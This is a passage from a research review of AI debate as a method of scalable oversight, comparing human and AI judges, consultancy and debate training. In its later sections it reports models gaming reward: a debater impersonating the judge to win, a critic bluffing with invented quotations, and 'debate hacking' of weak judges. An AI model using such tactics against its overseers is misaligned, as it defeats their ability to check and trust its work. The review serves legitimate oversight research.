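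DebateCV also differs from debate as oversight by assigning sides. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the two debaters may give the same answer, so an honest one never has to defend something false. DebateCV's roles force one side into a weak case whenever a claim is plainly true or plainly false. For example, the Negative had to dispute that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, which is a matter of record. It argued that "confirmed" could mean the day she took up her duties, 27 October, but the Moderator wasn't misled.

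Many oversight experiments also assign sides, and some put more pressure on the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues tell each debater that winning is the primary objective and forbid it to concede. DebateCV's prompts ask the debaters to determine whether the claim is true, and when a new round begins, the Affirmative's prompt asks whether it agrees with its opponent. DebateCV's debaters therefore have less incentive to mislead the judge than debaters trained or told to win, so a Moderator that judges their debates well may do worse when debaters are trying to deceive it.

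### A cheap test bed, or a different method?

Synthetic debate is arguably a cheap test bed for oversight. Kenton and colleagues used weak models in place of human judges partly to save money and run experiments faster. Irving and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, because people can't judge every debate. DebateCV costs about a fifth of a cent per claim. It also works on real political and medical claims, where the evidence is messy and neither side is guaranteed to be right, while many oversight experiments use multiple-choice questions about stories.

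DebateCV also tries a remedy suggested by Kenton and colleagues, who suspected that their AI judges did poorly partly because models get little training in judging debates, and recommended fine-tuning them on that task. This training made DebateCV's Moderator 19 percentage points more accurate when its evidence came from an automatic search. Some of that gain could come from learning how AVeriTeC's annotators apply their four labels, but the result makes Kenton and colleagues' suspicion more plausible.

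The other view is that these are different methods that share a name. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguish deliberative debate, which Du and colleagues introduced, from adversarial debate before a judge, and say that they mean the first. Elasky and colleagues, writing about oversight, make much the same distinction. Under this distinction, which is based only on the form of the exchange, DebateCV belongs with oversight because it has opposing debaters and a judge. But Irving and colleagues' argument for honesty depends on debaters who train to win. DebateCV's debaters have nothing to gain or lose, so its results have no bearing on that argument. He and colleagues also didn't set out to test it; the final version of their paper doesn't cite the 2018 proposal.

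The second view is more accurate for DebateCV as published. BARRED is closer to oversight in one respect, because its judges have no human labels to learn from and their decisions determine what the system learns. But it trains neither the Advocate nor the judges, and its judges are no weaker than the model whose work they check.

Researchers could adapt DebateCV's materials to test debate as oversight. They would hide the AVeriTeC labels during training, reward the debaters for convincing a weaker judge, and use the labels only at the end to check whether the judge's verdicts had become more accurate. This would extend Arnesen and colleagues' experiment from short stories to real claims. The judge would still be a model, though, and the arguments that mislead a model may differ from those that mislead a person.

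## Experiments with human judges

Alicia Parrish and colleagues published the first two studies of debate with people in 2022. Human debaters argued over hard reading-comprehension questions, taking one turn each in one study and two in the other. Kenton and colleagues report that neither format made judges significantly more accurate. Debate did better in the next two projects, which hid the text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it.

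### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. They hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters, as Julian Michael recalled in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could show the judge passages that the system verified as real quotations. Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good). When AI models argued in place of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues expect having an opponent to matter more as models get better at making convincing but wrong arguments.

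Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stronger models and careful prompting, and found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between AI debaters outperformed consultancy. Human judges of debates reached up to 88% accuracy and were better calibrated than judges of consultancy. Debate also kept its lead when the researchers discarded verdicts below a confidence threshold, whatever threshold they chose. With an AI judge, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. Michael noted in the talk that this AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time, so the fall reflects the judge's gullibility more than it reflects consultancy in general.

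Hiding the text from the judge makes the test easier for debate. Suppose the question is why a ship's captain turned back, and one sentence in the story mentions a fuel leak. The honest debater quotes the sentence, the system certifies it, and the judge quickly gets decisive evidence. The other debater can't invent a rival passage. In consultancy, someone arguing for the wrong answer never quotes the sentence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with the same text can counter this by quoting that evidence.

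Oversight will often face a different problem, in which the judge has the information but can't evaluate it. For example, a judge might have a program's complete code and still be unable to tell whether it is secure, and quoting a line of it would not settle the question. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one way in which a model may be stronger than its supervisor. The judges in these experiments also had no prior opinion to overcome, so almost any true information could help them. Michael and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test judges with strong prior views.

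### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues did not use a hidden text, and they recorded what judges believed beforehand. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market, and the false one was that it concentrated on exploratory research. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement. About half of the judges started with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one.

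Each of the 507 participants judged only one case. They picked one of the two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. The same model played the consultant.

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but the judges became more confident.

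The debate group began well below 50% accuracy, so confusion alone could explain about half of its gain. If the debate had merely confused people and made them guess, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. With so few judges, the margin of error on the final 57.6% is about ten points either way, so this result alone can't rule out guessing. It also doesn't show that debate beats consultancy, because the two groups finished only nine points apart and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Adding the people who read a debate on their own before discussing it with others gives better evidence. In this larger group, 61.3% were right after reading, which would be unlikely if they were guessing.

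Judges' confidence after the debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more, 74% were right. At 85 or more, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident. Rechecking only the less confident verdicts would therefore catch many errors but miss some of the most firmly held ones.

Some of the other results favour debate, but only weakly. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four percentage points more than the others, but the difference was not significant. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. After the debate on US policy, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand. They take this as a sign that the benefit transfers,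 but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so accuracy may not have improved.

### Juries and discussion

Carro and colleagues then combined individual verdicts into group verdicts. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the human experiments. Both gains were significant. Much of the advantage over a single judge could come from ordinary averaging. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 66% of the time.

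Group discussion did not make judges more accurate after they had read the debate. Reading it raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. They then talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, after which their accuracy was 62.2%. In another condition, a person deliberated with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not a significant change. On this evidence, an organisation with several judges should collect their verdicts separately, without a group discussion.

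Even after a debate, these judges were weak verifiers. Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct, and a judge reviews them all with 57.6% accuracy on both correct and incorrect answers. The judge will reject about 12 of the 20 wrong answers, but also about 34 of the 80 right ones. Of the answers the judge accepts, 84% will be correct, compared with 80% of the full set. A jury with 65.3% accuracy would raise this to 88%.

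### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, and the results were quite different from those for human judges. Most of the larger models usually answered correctly even before reading a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly after reading the debates, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than chance.

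To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues also told models what to believe about a topic. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, it chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% after, so the debate seems to have reinforced the error. Consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21% when the assigned belief was false, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. Other models responded better to debate. Averaged over true and false assigned beliefs, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

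An assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The prompt instructed the model to answer from a given perspective and to revise it if the debate contained strong reasons to do so. A model that keeps its false belief may be unpersuaded, or it may be following the first instruction more closely than the second.

Panels of AI judges did not make up for these weaknesses. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, and forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3%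 to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in these mixed panels different demographic profiles, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models.

Debate helped Khan and colleagues' AI judges but mostly didn't help those of Carro and colleagues, who suggest this is because debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. This explanation fits the large models, which had little left to learn, but not Gemma-3-4B, which had plenty of room to improve and got much worse. The judge must therefore also be able to follow the argument.

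### Claims about COVID-19

People can be harder to persuade on topics they care about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people for their views on COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed factual claims from a set of 121, which experts had checked against scientific articles. Holding the mainstream view doesn't settle such claims, since a person who believes in masks may still not know whether a homemade cloth mask blocks aerosols as well as a surgical one. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant and could cite reference sources. The judges questioned it over three rounds, in sessions of about 11 minutes.

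Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The final ten-point difference was significant, though all 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than that total suggests.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15 points compared with 5 for sceptics. This difference arose because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. The difference may be due to chance, since neither the 5-point advantage among sceptics nor the test of whether the effect differed between the groups was significant.

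Debate mainly helped judges keep right answers. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate had no clear advantage in correcting wrong answers. Among judges who were very confident in a wrong answer, 42% changed their minds in consultancy and 33% in debate, but this difference was also not significant.

The consultancy sessions also show how much people defer to an adviser. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it argued for the right answer and 63% of those where it argued for the wrong one, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But judges who started out right ended up wrong about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

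Calibration was also better with debate than with consultancy, where it was poor. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the *Brier score*, which averages the squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate judges did slightly better than that, at 0.231, while consultancy judges did worse, at 0.335. Both groups were most overconfident when their confidence was above 80%.

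### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the profile of each human judge, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. These *persona* judges were right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile in 69.8%. The researchers also tested AI judges on claims about climate change, to see whether the findings extended beyond COVID-19.

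They conclude that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI. The accuracy figures support this, but the persona judges don't seem to reproduce the judgement of the people they imitate. In debates, they gave the same verdict as their human counterparts 66% of the time. With accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1%, the two groups would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4o without a profile agreed with the human judges slightly more often, at 68%. So when a persona judge judges a debate correctly, that is weak evidence that a person with the same profile would too. Carro and colleagues also assigned beliefs to models, but their models were only about as accurate as humans.

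### When the judge already trusts the AI

In all the consultancies described so far, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who trusted it blindly would be right only about half the time. Real AI systems are right much more often, and people know it. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research, a group that studies AI oversight, and colleagues from several other institutions examined how this knowledge affects judges. Their paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), begins with a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with an AI model answered hard questions better than either did alone.

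The transcripts suggest a simple explanation for part of that success. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered wrongly (4.5 and 5.6 on average), and accuracy was highest among those who sent none. However, this correlation could also arise if people talked longer about harder questions. The suspected strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error in the model's reasoning, but it stops working as oversight once the model knows more than the person about everything.

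The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues included a small test of debate. They asked 192 people questions with two possible answers about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with GPT-3.5, and half also saw one AI-written argument for each answer. The people who could only chat were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer. The debate was very short, with one argument per side, and Recchia and colleagues say they did not test stronger forms. Recchia, with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), has also studied longer exchanges in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

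The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* is relevant to every protocol in which the judge knows the AI's answer, although it did not involve debate. The researchers paid 106 British freelancers to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. They knew that the answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

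The guidance didn't help, as participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so hours of checking produced verdicts no better than its own. Research did help people distinguish good answers from bad, since it raised their confidence more when GPT-4 was right, but it also raised their confidence when GPT-4 was wrong.

The participants' comments help explain this. Many treated the absence of a contradiction as confirmation, and one wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Contradictions were hard to find. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson towards the right answer. A debater assigned to the other side would at least have pointed to a possible contradiction, but the experiment had no such condition, so it is unknown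 whether that would have been enough.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who argued | What the judge had to go on | Right after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled human debaters | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 84% | Consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | AI models | Certified quotations from a hidden story | 78% | Consultancy 80% |
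| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with reference sources | Citations, and answers to the judge's questions | 70% | Consultancy 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Six short statements | 58% | Consultancy 49% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | An AI model | One argument per side and a chat with GPT-3.5 | 73% | Chat alone 69%, GPT-3.5 alone 75% |

Accuracy after debate was highest where judges could check the arguments against something reliable. Certified quotations were the most reliable, but cited sources were still useful. Carro and colleagues' judges read at most 600 words of argument and had no text to check it against. The ability to check arguments is a plausible explanation for the difference in accuracy, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it. For example, Rahman and colleagues' judges were already right 63% of the time before the debate,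 compared with 41% for Carro and colleagues' judges. Rahman and colleagues' judges had the higher final accuracy, but Carro and colleagues' judges improved more, by 16 percentage points compared with 7.

Having an opponent made a difference with Khan and colleagues' AI debaters but not with Michael and colleagues', perhaps because Khan and colleagues' were stronger. Weak debaters can't explain the modest final accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment, which used the most capable debater of all.

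The sharpest disagreement, between Recchia and colleagues and the other studies, comes largely from the choice of comparison. Debate can easily beat an adviser who is wrong half the time and still lose to one who is right 75% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. Carro and colleagues' later experiment isn't such a test, because its consultant also argued for an assigned statement instead of choosing its own. Their AI results suggest that debate would have trouble winning such a comparison, since GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time on their statements without a debate, while people who had read a debate were right 58% of the time.

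Simply asking the AI works only if the AI is honest, which is what oversight is supposed to check. A consultant who is wrong half the time represents an AI that may be trying to mislead, while open consultancy represents one that is usually honest but sometimes mistaken. Debate has some support in the first case, but in the second, no human experiment has yet shown that it improves on simply trusting the AI.

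The human experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues also lack a comparison with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. If judges did as well with double consultancy as with debate, the rebuttals would add nothing to the benefit of hearing both sides. Arnesen and colleagues introduced double consultancy in their experiments with AI judges. It was the strongest alternative to debate that they tested, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper.

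## Experiments with AI judges, and training on their decisions

The comparisons missing from the human studies would be expensive to run with people. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues took about five million model calls. Training debaters with human judges would be harder still, because it requires verdicts on thousands of debates, faster than any panel of people could supply them. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters, so that the gap between the models represents the gap between a person and a more capable AI.

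Experiments with AI judges can show whether arguments make a judge of limited ability more accurate, and what debaters learn to do when their reward depends on the judge's verdicts. They can't show that people would follow the same arguments, and Carro and colleagues' AI judges often reacted to debates differently from their human ones. An AI judge may also share blind spots with debaters from the same family of models. But if developers come to use each generation of models to supervise the next, these experiments will test the kind of judge used in practice, rather than a substitute for a human one.

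### When the judge can see everything

In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and four models as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage was ability. The ninth task combined text with images.

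Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every task. It reliably beat having the judge answer alone only on tasks with an article hidden from the judge, and even there it didn't help Gemma 7B. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, whose arguments gave it little new information, and Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates.

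They also compared the two methods when the AI defends the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks with nothing hidden, judges were about equally accurate with open consultancy and open debate, but made different mistakes. In open consultancy, they accepted the consultant's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers and somewhat more of the right ones. That makes open debate the better choice for a developer who plans to train on the verdicts.

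Elasky and colleagues again used fully visible problems, this time with newer models. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether it was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics.

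They scored judges with *macro-F1*, the average of one score for how well a judge identifies right answers and another for how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 61% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.38. In the table, "answer only" means the judge saw the proposed solution and no further argument.

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
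|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
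| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes for debate over consultancy: the first four rows, and gpt-oss on mathematics. However, the gpt-oss judge did just as well on mathematics with the answer alone, so debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant lowered the judge's score and the critic restored it. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, scored lower on mathematics after a full consultancy or a full debate than with the answer alone. Reading only the critic's opening statement left its score unchanged.

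They conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability before debate helps, but it doesn't have to be able to solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, yet it gained more from debate, compared with seeing only the answer, than any other judge. The gpt-oss judge could solve 59% of the programming tasks and gained nothing from debate on them. The successful judges all checked the critic's claims. In a review of correct verdicts on code, Qwen3.5-35B had done its own checking in 98% of cases after a debate. The gpt-oss-20B judge had done so in 82% of cases after consultancy but only 31% after debate, when it tended to summarise the critic instead. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on code the gpt-oss critic wasn't. The experiments included too few pairings to separate these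 two conditions.

Even the good judges may check less than they appear to. On the pairings that benefited in the original study, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it caught, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is because critics tend to fail on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's conclusion without checking it.

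That would be a serious weakness if the critic wanted to mislead, but these critics had no incentive to, since they could agree with the proposer. In a comment on the follow-up, Julian Michael objected that the method looked more like an assisted grader than like adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 overstates debate's advantage, because it gives higher scores to judges who approve and reject in more equal numbers. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and answered the second with plain accuracy figures, which showed debate ahead of consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in the same five cases.

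On the pairings where debate helped in the original study, a single critique was enough, because judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

### Cooperation instead of competition

If judges mostly follow the models that argue before them, letting those models settle the question between themselves might work better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question and one of them was right. In standard debate, each model defended its original answer to the end. In *disagreement resolution*, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their dispute depended. At each of up to five turns, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model,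 either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the exchange and answered the question.

Judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, the new method, and 49.2% after standard debate. The new method did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and model pair. Since one of the two answers was always right, random guessing would have scored 50%, slightly more than judges scored after standard debate. Judges were right 57.0% of the time after double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, so the rebuttals in standard debate appear to have lowered accuracy.

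The 62.1% score mostly measures how often two models agree on the right answer after discussion, so we can learn little about the judges from it. The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in at least 99.5% of those cases. Always taking the answer of the more accurate model in each pair, without any discussion, would have scored 64.6%.

The advantage also depended heavily on the models. It was 21.3 points when GLM-4.6 argued with Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4.3 when GPT-4o argued with Claude Sonnet 4. With the second pair, stronger judges did about three or four points better with ordinary debate. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are broadly honest. If both models agree on a falsehood, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement is likely to accept it, whereas in a debate with assigned sides one model still has to object.

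Competitive debate did even worse in a study of error detection. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a response written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. They used the F2 score, which penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini working alone averaged 81.0 out of 100. When it debated Llama-3.1-70B from opposite sides, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score fell to 62.1. The debaters misstated what the task required and made overconfident claims, which Chen and colleagues call *debate hacking*. Changing the judge could change the score of competitive debate by almost 23 points.

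A collaborative version scored 83.5. Its debaters had to back their claims with quotations that a program checked word for word, look for flaws in their own case and concede points the other side got right. This version also skipped the debate when the two models agreed from the start. That rule alone doesn't explain the difference, because competitive debate improved under the same rule but still scored lower.

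Chen and colleagues offer a reason from game theory. A debater who wants only to win benefits equally from true and false statements and can make either without penalty. In one possible equilibrium, the debaters' statements convey nothing about the truth and a sensible judge ignores them. The wish to win therefore can't guarantee an informative debate by itself. The theorems about debate also assume a judge who can correctly settle the last claim in dispute, which these experiments lacked.

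### How a verdict becomes a reward

The debaters in all these experiments had only been told to argue. The original proposal was to train them through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can calculate the reward when the answers are known, but otherwise the reward has to come from the judge's verdict.

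In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) convert a judge's votes into rewards. Alice writes a solution to a mathematics problem, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

Training on this number rewards whatever persuades the judge. Suppose Alice produces 100 wrong solutions and the judge passes only three, each of which calls a doubtful step "a standard result". Those three earn the reward, so the phrase appears more often in the next batch, and more wrong solutions pass. This is *reward hacking*, in which the score rises because the model exploits the judge's errors, and it can happen without any plan to deceive. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that the problem is structural when a model trains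 on its own judgements, because a judge's rating of an answer it has been shown may not depend on whether the answer is correct.

Debate might help because Bob is rewarded for exposing Alice's tricks. But Bob is trained on the same judge's decisions, so he can also learn to trick the judge.

### What happened when debaters trained

Arnesen and colleagues used copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as debaters and a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge's four-point gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁶). When the researchers trained consultants to persuade the same judge, its accuracy showed no such gain. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, but the judge's accuracy still didn't improve as the consultants became more persuasive.

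This was encouraging, but the debaters argued for assigned answers about a story the judge couldn't see. The experiment could show that training made debates more useful to the judge, but not that it would make a model's own answers more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that directly on competition-style mathematics, with nothing hidden and with Alice free to give any answer. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. In the debate training, the researchers used the known answers only to measure progress. They compared debate with a baseline that trained Alice without Bob, using the same judge, a method called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF. They also trained Alice on the known answers to get an approximate upper limit on performance.

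On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the known answers, though it gained only 2.1 percentage points.

The larger difference came after the peak. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice didn't show these late-stage habits, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer, and her accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful in practice because developers without known answers can't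 tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

Some of this durability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay hacking, but it would not explain the higher peak as easily.

Debate also needed a word limit to work. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques became very long and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. But 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

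They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Giving Alice a rebuttal, which hadn't helped with the normal judge, nearly restored the accuracy that debate had achieved with that judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals are useless may therefore hold only for critics who aren't trained to win, or for judges strong enough to resist bluffing.

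A concurrent 2026 study by Wells and colleagues had a similar design but a less reassuring result. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, its solutions also became more accurate during debate training, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. They suspect the problems were too easy. The starting model could already solve most of them, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running both designs on the same problems.

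It is also unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that Alice and Bob must learn together. They also cite Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising it added little. If a fixed critic is enough, much of the benefit comes from having a second opinion, and the contest between two learning debaters matters less than the 2018 proposal suggested.

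### More truthful or more persuasive?

In the mathematics experiments, training affected the two roles differently. Alice's solutions became more accurate, even when her prompt told her to give wrong answers. Early in training, she sometimes revealed the instruction with lines such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later she ignored it and solved the problems normally, presumably because a correct solution was easier to defend. This is the effect that Irving and colleagues hoped for. The test was mild, though, because a prompt is probably easier to override than a learned tendency. The baseline also overrode the prompt, so overriding it didn't require an opponent.

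Bob's critiques didn't become more honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way with both prompts. He rarely conceded, though he often had at first, and he mixed real gaps in Alice's reasoning with quibbles about the wording of the problem. This happened because his reward rises only when Alice's falls, so agreeing with a correct solution lowers it.

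Changing the reward didn't easily fix this. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when the researchers trained him with the known answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the true verdict, perhaps because the judge's decisions were noisy or hard to change. Evidently, a critic can classify solutions accurately and still have difficulty convincing a weaker judge.

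Arnesen and colleagues are more positive about the arguments themselves, having found signs that debate training made speeches stronger and more informative than consultancy training did. Their debaters could quote from the story and the system marked verified quotations, so a persuasive speech often had to contain real evidence. Bob had no comparable check on what he said about Alice's solution, and he made up quotations when arguing to the weakened judge.

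So better answers don't guarantee better rationales. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, even if the steps were faulty. A judge's written explanation could also repeat an error that Bob invented, which would make it false even though it was faithful to the debate and perhaps to the decision. In mathematics, the researchers could discover such cases by comparing verdicts with known answers. They expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions, where no such comparison is available.

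## Benchmark tests of debate as a fact-checker and answer-checker

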